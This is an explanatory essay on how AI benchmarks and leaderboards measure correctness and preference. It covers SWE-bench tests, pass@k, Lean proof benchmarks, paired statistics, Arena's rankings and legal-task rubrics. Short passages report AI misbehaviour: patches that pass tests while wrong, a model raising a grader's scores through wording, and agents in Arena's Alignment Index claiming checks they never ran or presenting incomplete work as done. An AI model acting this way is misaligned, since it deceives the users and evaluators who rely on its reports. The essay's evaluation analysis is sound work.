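SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, takes its tasks from real software projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then writes a change to the code, called a patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two groups of tests, both of which the patch must pass. The first group fails before the patch and should pass afterwards, which shows the patch solved the problem. The second group passes before the patch and should still pass afterwards, which shows the patch didn't break anything else.

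Models can write a different program on each attempt, so researchers often let them try several times. The metric pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If c of n attempts passed,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. If 3 of 10 attempts passed, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

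Calculating 1 − 0.7⁵ instead would give 83%. This simpler method underestimates on average because it treats the observed 30% as the model's exact success rate.

A pass@5 of 92% is useful to someone who can tell which of the five programs works, such as a programmer with good tests, but someone who runs the first program they get has only a 30% chance of success. Where reliability matters, a better measure is the chance that all k attempts pass, which is C(c, k) / C(n, k) when c of n attempts pass. A model that passes on 9 of 10 attempts has a pass@5 of 100%, but only a 50% chance that five attempts chosen from the ten all pass.

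Google DeepMind's new benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, applies this stricter standard to easy questions, counting only those a model gets right every time. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4%.

### Tests that are too weak

Gupta and Joshi describe a study that expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, after which pass@k fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k.

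*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had already screened for quality. It first added tests for code that the existing tests never reached, then generated plausible but wrong patches that passed and wrote more tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed before. All 30 leading entries changed rank, according to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026).

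Some of those rejected patches may have been correct. The new tests were derived from each project's official fix, so they can require behaviour that nobody asked for. Before its main evaluation, *SWE-ABS* found this problem in 53 of the 500 tasks and revised or removed the tests. Gupta and Joshi mention a similar check on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, in which only about half of the programs that stronger tests rejected were wrong. The change in every rank shows how much a leaderboard can depend on its tests, but the new order may still be wrong.

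Tests are even weaker against someone trying to fool them. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi review, repeated attempts produced a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Ordinary mistakes are less likely to get through, so this figure measures how open the tests are to abuse, not how many passing patches are wrong.

### Tests that are too strict

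A test can also require details that the task never mentions. If the official fix adds a function called parse_date and a test calls that function, a patch that solves the problem but names the function read_date will fail.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks, had tests that rejected correct solutions. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that OpenAI picked these tasks because models failed them, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, those 82 tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. With that many faulty tasks, a score of 85% rather than 80% is weak evidence that a model writes better code.

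Strict tests make leaked solutions more useful. A model that has seen the official fix can name the function parse_date to match it, while an equally good programmer who hasn't seen the fix has to guess the name. OpenAI also cited leaked solutions as a reason for dropping the benchmark.

Newer benchmarks have the same problems, but their makers are looking for them more systematically. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), researchers used a language model to compare each task's instructions with its tests. They also ran four coding agents on every task and had a language model judge whether the agent or the task caused each failure. Together the two checks flagged 200 of 731 tasks. The researchers repaired some and discarded others, leaving 642. Some of the flags may have been false alarms, and examining agents' failures is less likely to reveal tests that are too easy. Even so, researchers can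 find, publish and correct an error in a test, which is hard to do with a mistaken vote.

### Formal proofs

A proof checker such as Lean is the strictest verifier in common use. Once its core, the kernel, accepts a proof, the formal statement is proved. The main remaining question is whether that statement matches the intended problem.

Small choices in translation can change whether a statement is true. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The rule a − b + b = a holds for all integers, but if the translator declares a and b to be natural numbers, it fails for a = 2 and b = 3, because the left side is then 3. No model can prove the translated rule. The same declaration makes "a − b is never negative" true, although it is false for integers.

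Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such faults in five Lean benchmarks. Automatic checks produced 4,833 findings in about 10,000 problems, and 398 of these were mechanically confirmed, for example by a counterexample to the theorem. These counts are not an error rate, because many problems appear in several versions of the same benchmark and many of the unconfirmed findings may be harmless. In one benchmark, the checks found 199 uses of axioms or placeholders. Lean accepts these without proof, so a model could "prove" a theorem stated this way by citing it.

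Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 faulty problems by hand to see how faults affect scores. Two models had solved none of the original versions, which were unprovable, but after the correction one solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, some formal statements were easier than the original problems, and models' scores fell when people repaired those statements. These two kinds of fault have opposite effects on scores and can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that the statements are sound.

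The same thing happens outside benchmarks. An AI system called Aristotle solved a formal version of problem 124 from the list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than the one Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

The software around the kernel can fail too. A bug in older versions of Lean let one command report success without a properly checked proof, and at least three proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and stricter checking tools are now available. Faulty statements are harder to eliminate, because someone has to understand both the original problem and its translation.

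### Written proofs

Most people want a proof they can read, and most problems have no formal version, so experts usually mark the written proof against a model solution and a marking scheme. They can see that an argument answers the wrong question, give credit for a good idea with a small gap, and accept a method that the model solution doesn't use. Marking takes time and specialist knowledge, and experts can disagree about how serious a gap is.

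Careful human marking also contains errors. PRM800K is a large collection of human judgments on individual steps in math solutions, and about 20% of its labels are wrong, according to Gupta and Joshi. Markers can make such a mistake at every step, so they have more chances to make one when a proof is longer.

Language models can mark proofs much faster than people can. GPT-5.2 marked physics answers more accurately when it had the official solution, and having one is likely to help with proofs too. But comparing a proof with an official solution is less conclusive than comparing a number with a reference answer, because a valid proof may use a completely different approach.

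Style can influence these graders as it influences voters. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model learned to get higher scores from a second model that graded each step of its reasoning. Rephrasing the answers removed 43% of the gain, so much of the improvement had been in the wording.

The two approaches can be combined by having a language model translate a written answer into Lean and then try to prove it there. In one such system, 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct. The rest were wrong despite having a formal proof, most likely because the translation had changed their meaning.

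### Comparing two models on the same questions

Once a verifier has marked the answers, the next step is to decide whether a difference between two models' scores could be luck. Giving both models the same questions helps, because neither can get an easier set. In *More Effort or a Different Model?*, each model reviewed the same 90 patches.

Take A and B again, with accuracies of 90% and 80%, and let them answer the same 1,000 questions.

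| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 735 | 165 |
| A wrong | 65 | 35 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 165 questions that A alone got right and the 65 that B alone got right. The other 770 don't show which model is more accurate. If the models were equally accurate, each of the 230 remaining questions would be like a coin toss. A would win about 115 of them, with a standard deviation of √230 / 2, or 7.6. A actually won 165, which is 50 more, or about 6.6 standard deviations. The general formula is

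z = (x − y) / √(x + y)

where x and y are the numbers of questions that only A and only B got right. By convention, a z above about 2 is enough to rule out luck. Chance would produce a z of 6.6 or more, in either direction, less than once in ten billion comparisons.

Suppose people vote on the same 1,000 pairs of answers. If the voters are as accurate as Arena's mathematics voters and the answers don't differ in style, A would win 52.4% of the votes on average. That is 524 votes, 24 more than half. The standard deviation is √1,000 / 2, or 15.8, so z is about 1.5. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. Arena would need about 19,000 votes to reach the answer key's z of 6.6.

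Most of the votes add noise but no information about accuracy. If voters always recognised the correct answer but chose at random when both answers were right or both were wrong, A would win 550 votes and z would be 3.2, half the value from McNemar's test. Voters' mistakes halve z again. If voters made no mistakes and called a tie in those cases, the votes would give the same z as McNemar's test.

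In experiments with known labels, Levtsov and Ustalov found that scores such as accuracy gave more reliable overall rankings than pairwise comparisons, which needed more data when ties were common. They also tested three programs that answered at random. All three had equal accuracy, but the pairwise ranking placed one above the others.

A verifier's mistakes reduce its advantage, though usually not by much. If it accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share g of right ones, a model with true accuracy p will score

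f + (1 − f − g)p

The measured gap between two models is therefore the true gap multiplied by 1 − f − g, provided that the verifier's error rates are the same for both. With the rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, a true gap of 10 points would measure as 9.0. With the poor language model grader that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, it would measure as 5.0. In the vote, the same 10-point gap puts A's win rate only 2.4 points above 50%.

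No such formula helps if the verifier treats the models differently, as it did with the full stops. A faulty verifier could produce a z of 6.6 in favour of the less accurate model. McNemar's test also assumes that the questions are independent. Asking 100 questions ten times each doesn't give 1,000 independent results, because a model that misunderstands a question once will probably misunderstand it again.

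### Easy questions and narrow tests

Once models answer most questions correctly, a benchmark loses its power to separate them, and researchers call it saturated. Suppose A improves to 99% and B to 98%, so B still makes twice as many mistakes. If A alone is right on 20 of 1,000 questions and B alone on 10, z falls to 1.8.

Benchmark makers can respond by replacing the easy questions, as Artificial Analysis did in its October revision. This lowered most models' scores even though the models hadn't changed, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. Harder questions also tend to need more specialised knowledge, which makes mistakes in the answer key more likely and harder to notice.

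A more basic objection is that benchmarks cover only part of what people want from a model. The fields in AA-Omniscience account for 44% of US wages, according to Jackson and colleagues, but its answers are all short facts such as names, dates and numbers. A lawyer needs to know such facts but spends much more time applying them to a client's case. Even among the mathematics prompts in Jung's Arena data, most had no definite answer to check.

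Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, but none of the six did the work to the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

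## Using correctness and preference together

Neither a high accuracy score nor popularity with voters guarantees that an answer is useful. Surge AI describes an Arena vote on a request to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. The winning reply gave a five-year plan with sample portfolios and a growth table that ended at $12 billion, while the losing reply said this was mathematically impossible. The losing reply was the one to trust, because the money would have to grow about 25-fold every year.

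The opposite failure, a correct but unhelpful answer, is less striking. A pupil who asks how to solve 3x + 5 = 17 and is told only "4" has the correct answer but still can't solve the next equation.

In July 2026, Arena compared its preference scores with scores for factual accuracy and found only a weak positive correlation, so either score is a poor guide to the other.

### Three ways to combine them

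In the earlier example, models A and B have accuracies of 90% and 80%. Out of 1,000 questions, both are right on 735, only A on 165, only B on 65, and neither on 35.

Two companies have to choose between A and B. One sells a tutoring product, and people prefer B's explanation in 60% of the pairs where both answers are right. The other runs a calculation service that returns a single figure, such as the monthly payment on a loan, so two correct answers are equally good.

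**Metric by prompt type.** Jung and colleagues propose letting users choose a metric for each kind of prompt, such as accuracy for mathematics and votes for open-ended requests. If a share v of the prompts is verifiable, one way to combine the results is

score = v × accuracy + (1 − v) × win rate

Every question in the example has a definite answer, so under this rule both companies would choose A. That suits the calculation service, but the rule ignores B's clearer explanations, which matter to the tutoring company. It also misses factual errors in open-ended replies, such as a wrong date in otherwise good feedback on a history essay. Finally, it arbitrarily treats a point of accuracy as equal to a point of win rate.

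Jung's own tool can't apply this rule yet because Arena's data contain only votes, but it lets people select and weight categories of prompts. Ten practitioners tried it. One, who was choosing a model for mathematics teaching, in effect judged how much an error would matter, giving little weight to a model's poor results on comparing decimals because students could probably manage that themselves.

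**Correctness first.** Under this rule, a correct answer always beats an incorrect one. People choose only when both are correct, and two incorrect answers count as a tie. If x is the share of questions that only A gets right, c the share that both get right, d the share that both get wrong, and s the share of the both-right pairs that A wins, then

A's win rate = x + cs + d/2

For the calculation service, s is 0.5 and A wins 55%. For the tutoring product, s is 0.4 and A wins 47.7%, so B leads even though none of its wrong answers beat a right one. B takes the lead once it wins more than 56.8% of the pairs in which both answers are right. The win rate doesn't show whether a model ranks where it does because its answers are right or because they are clear, and it doesn't measure how far off a wrong answer is.

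A company that wants a firmer guarantee can set a minimum accuracy, say 85%, and use preference to choose among the models that reach it. In this example, only A does. But a cutoff treats 99% accuracy the same as 86%, and on 1,000 questions a score near 85% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so models near the cutoff can pass or fail by chance.

The tutoring company could instead score each model separately on accuracy and on how often people prefer its answer when both answers in a comparison are correct.

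| | Accuracy | Preferred when both are right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% |
| B | 80% | 60% |

The accuracy column has to come from a verifier, not from raters' impressions. Reporting accuracy and preference in separate columns leaves out less information than the other designs, but the decision falls to readers who may not know how to weigh the two. It also doesn't show whether B's wrong answers are convincing. A third column could give the share of B's wrong answers that people chose over a correct answer from A.

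### Putting a price on errors

To weigh the two columns, a company can charge a cost k for each wrong answer, as some factual tests do, and credit each correct one with its average value, v. For a model with accuracy p, the average value of an answer is then

pv − (1 − p)k

For the tutoring product, one unit is one pupil who can solve a similar problem alone afterwards. Suppose that in a trial, 60% of pupils can do so after a correct answer from A, and 75% after one from B. Out of 100 questions, A then teaches 90 × 0.6 = 54 pupils and B teaches 80 × 0.75 = 60. Here k is the harm done when a pupil learns a wrong method. For the calculation service, every correct figure is worth one unit.

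| Cost of a wrong answer | Tutoring, A | Tutoring, B | Calculation, A | Calculation, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 60 | 90 | 80 |
| 0.6 | 48 | 48 | 84 | 68 |
| 2 | 34 | 20 | 70 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | −40 | 40 | −20 |
| 10 | −46 | −140 | −10 | −120 |

B is the better tutor as long as a wrong answer sets the pupil back by less than 0.6 of a successful lesson. That might be true if a teacher goes over the work the next day. If the pupil practises the wrong method for a month and needs two lessons to unlearn it, A is better.

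The calculation service should prefer A to B whatever an error costs, but using A may still lose money. If a correct figure earns £1 and a wrong one costs £20 to put right, A loses £110 per 100 questions. The service would then need a more accurate model or a way to catch the errors, and it couldn't learn this from any ranking of A against B.

The values in the formula can't come from votes, because pupils may like an explanation without learning from it. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) defends pairwise comparison but accepts that wins alone are not enough for safety thresholds or for weighing costs against benefits.

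A single k also hides differences in how serious errors are. Nineteen trivial errors and one ruinous one can do the same average harm as 20 moderate ones. Since people will disagree about k, it helps to publish the break-even point (0.6 in the tutoring example) along with the score.

Arena has used a weighted sum since July 2026, in an optional ranking that combines votes with fact checks. It chooses the models' scores to minimise

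(1 − w) × misfit with the votes + w × misfit with the fact checks

plus a small technical term. The default w is 25%. For the fact checks, a system of search agents estimates the probability that each checkable claim in a reply is true. If the averages for two replies are t_A and t_B, A's result is

1 / (1 + e^−((t_A − t_B)/T))

where T is a fixed number that gives the fact checks about the same spread as the votes. A reply with no checkable claims ties with a truthful reply and beats a false one.

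Arena checked more than 2 million claims this way. On the text leaderboard, 87% of the claims were true and the average reply contained five claims, so there were roughly two false claims for every three replies. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as w increased. Anthropic's models were generally more popular, and OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual.

This improves on votes alone, but w does not measure how serious an error is. A wrong dose and a wrong film date lower a reply's average equally. Padding can also raise the average. A reply with one true claim and one false one scores about 50%, and adding eight obvious truths would lift it to about 90% without correcting the false one.

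### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Real users' questions rarely come with a reference answer, and experts can't check every reply. They can fully check a random sample by looking up the claims, running the code and redoing the calculations. A cheaper judge, such as a small language model, then grades every reply, including those in the sample. Comparing the judge's grades with the experts' findings on the sample shows how far to trust each grade the judge gives.

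Sood sets out this method for estimating how often one model beats another, but it works the same way for accuracy. Let zᵢ be the judge's grade for reply i, and m(z) the share of sampled replies with grade z that the experts found correct. For n replies,

estimated accuracy = (m(z₁) + m(z₂) + … + m(zₙ)) / n

Suppose the judge accepts 9,000 of 10,000 replies. The experts check 500 of them, 440 that the judge accepted and 60 that it rejected. They find that 396 of the accepted replies (90%) and 24 of the rejected ones (40%) are correct. The estimated accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%, lower than the judge's 90% acceptance rate.

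Most of the precision here comes from the experts' sample, which alone would have given an estimate of 84% with a margin of error of 3.2 points. Adding the judge reduces the margin to 2.8 points, about as much as another 150 expert checks would. A better judge would reduce it much further. If the judge accepted 85% of the replies, and 98% of the accepted replies but only 10% of the rejected ones were correct, the margin would fall to about 1.5 points.

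Sood tried the pairwise version on public data in which GPT-4.1-nano was the cheap judge and GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels. No person checked the facts, so the results show how well a small model predicts a larger one's verdicts. The small model gave 61% of the replies the same score, 0.85. When it scored two replies differently, it agreed with GPT-5 about which was better 73.6% of the time.

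Most of those pairs compared replies to different prompts. Of the 49 pairs that shared a prompt, the judge called 23 ties and was right on 22 of the other 26 (84.6%). But 18 of those 26 involved a model whose replies GPT-5 always rated worse. The judge got all 18 right and four of the remaining eight. Eight pairs are too few to measure its accuracy, but they give no evidence that the judge can distinguish models of similar quality.

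The sample has to be random, because experts who check only the replies that users complain about will miss the convincing errors. Each model also needs its own sample, because a judge can be more lenient towards some models, as Li found with failed bug fixes from more capable agents. Language models acting as judges may also favour their own answers. In September 2026, Arena reported that they preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. Users' questions and the models also change over time, so an old sample may not represent current replies.

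### What Arena and Surge AI now measure

Arena has also begun to rank models without pairwise votes. In its Agent Mode, a model uses tools to carry out longer tasks, such as debugging a program or writing a report. The site assigns models to sessions at random and compares each model's average results with a common baseline. The ranking used five signals when it launched in June (Arena, 2026).

| Signal | What Arena records | Source |
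|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The last approval or disapproval of a task | User's click |
| Praise versus complaint | Whether praise outnumbers complaints | User's messages |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts a fix after correcting the agent | User's messages |
| Bash recovery | How many commands the agent needs to recover from a failed one | Computer's response |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | Computer's response |

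The first three signals have an advantage over an ordinary vote because people often try out the work before they react to it. But the signals still depend on what users notice, so someone who doesn't spot a wrong total will approve the spreadsheet that contains it.

The last two don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they are narrow. An agent can run every command without an error and still apply the wrong tax rate. "Hallucination" here refers only to invented tools, so it doesn't cover invented facts.

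Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, now lists task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability and bash reliability. Claude Fable 5.2 led the combined index by 107 points, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 was slightly ahead on task completion, at about a quarter of the cost per task. A buyer who cares mainly about finished work would miss this by looking only at the combined score.

According to its *Product Changelog* (2026), Arena introduced an Alignment Index on 8 October that measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. The comparison covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions, and the failures included agents claiming checks they had never performed. In June, Arena had described a similar fault it called "bluffing", in which an agent presents work as complete when it could have admitted that part was missing.

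These measures concern honesty more than correctness, since an agent can report its work truthfully and still get the answer wrong. But a false report can win approval for faulty work, because a user who reads that all the tests passed has less reason to run them.

Arena still relies partly on preference. Its AutoEvals, introduced on 30 July, rank models with reward models based on millions of votes. They can produce rankings without new votes, but they may reproduce the voters' mistakes.

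Surge AI's alternative, a leaderboard called Antidote, still relies on human judgment, but its raters are experts in the subject who use prompts from their own past work, often ones whose outcome they already know. Surge AI says the raters check every citation, run all the code and spend up to several hours on a response.

In one of its examples, a model answered a question about repairing dopamine receptors with links to real pages on PubMed, a database of medical research. The raters opened the links and found that the papers were unrelated to the answer's claims. In another, a rater who lived near Latham, New York, found that most of the restaurants a model recommended there didn't exist.

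Antidote addresses lack of knowledge and lack of checking, two of the main reasons voters miss errors. Using old prompts also helps, because the rater may have since learned which advice worked. But Surge AI supports its case with chosen examples, not a measured error rate. Raters also judge taste and candour, so a model's rank doesn't show how often its answers were wrong.

Both companies have a commercial stake in their own method. Arena also works with the developers it ranks, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Surge AI's launch post for Antidote is largely an attack on its competitor. Outsiders would need the underlying judgments to check either company's measurements.

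### Work that is only partly verifiable

Correctness and preference are hard to combine when only part of an answer can be checked, as in legal work. Anyone can verify whether a memo gives the right filing deadline, but not whether its argument will persuade a judge. One common method is a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with pairwise preferences on 30 legal tasks.

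Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels, labeled excellent, good and intermediate, based on instructions about how deep, precise and complete to be. Fifty-one lawyers each scored answers to some tasks with a rubric and made pairwise choices on others, giving 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices in total.

| | Rubrics | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
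| Single comparisons in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations make the difference between choices and rubric scores look larger than it is for a single judgment. Each task has only three quality levels, so swapping two neighbouring levels lowers its correlation from 1 to 0.5. Pooling about 50 choices per task also cancels out many individual mistakes. Single choices still matched the intended order 12.7 percentage points more often than rubric scores did.

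Much of that advantage may come from length. The better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker ones to reverse the difference in length and collected 300 more choices. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' preference for the better answers beyond chance, assuming that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If that share applied to all the pairs, choices would match the intended order only about 56% of the time without the effect of length. That is close to the rubrics' 54%, although length may have raised the rubric scores too.

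In law, a longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one misses, so favouring length isn't necessarily a bias. But the intended order ranks memos by how well Yang and colleagues told the model to write them, not by whether they are correct, and an "excellent" memo can still cite the wrong rule. The result is therefore better evidence about recognising thorough work than about recognising correct work.

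The rubrics may also have been a poor match for the differences between the answers, and other rubrics might do better. In about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, answers from different levels got the same number of points.

Two of the companies involved have an interest in the result. Harvey, which develops AI for lawyers, supplied the tasks and rubrics, and Snorkel AI, which sells data and evaluation services, recruited 40 of the lawyers. Each company also had an employee among the authors. Snorkel AI announced the study in *JudgmentBench* (2026), which calls preferences far more reliable than rubrics and doesn't mention length.

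Rubrics can still record specific errors, such as an invented case or a missing deadline, whereas a pairwise choice records only which memo the lawyer preferred. A law firm could check the deadlines and citations first, reject any memo that fails, and ask lawyers to choose among the rest. Yang and colleagues suggest a looser combination, in which lawyers use a rubric to guide their pairwise choices, but they haven't tested it.
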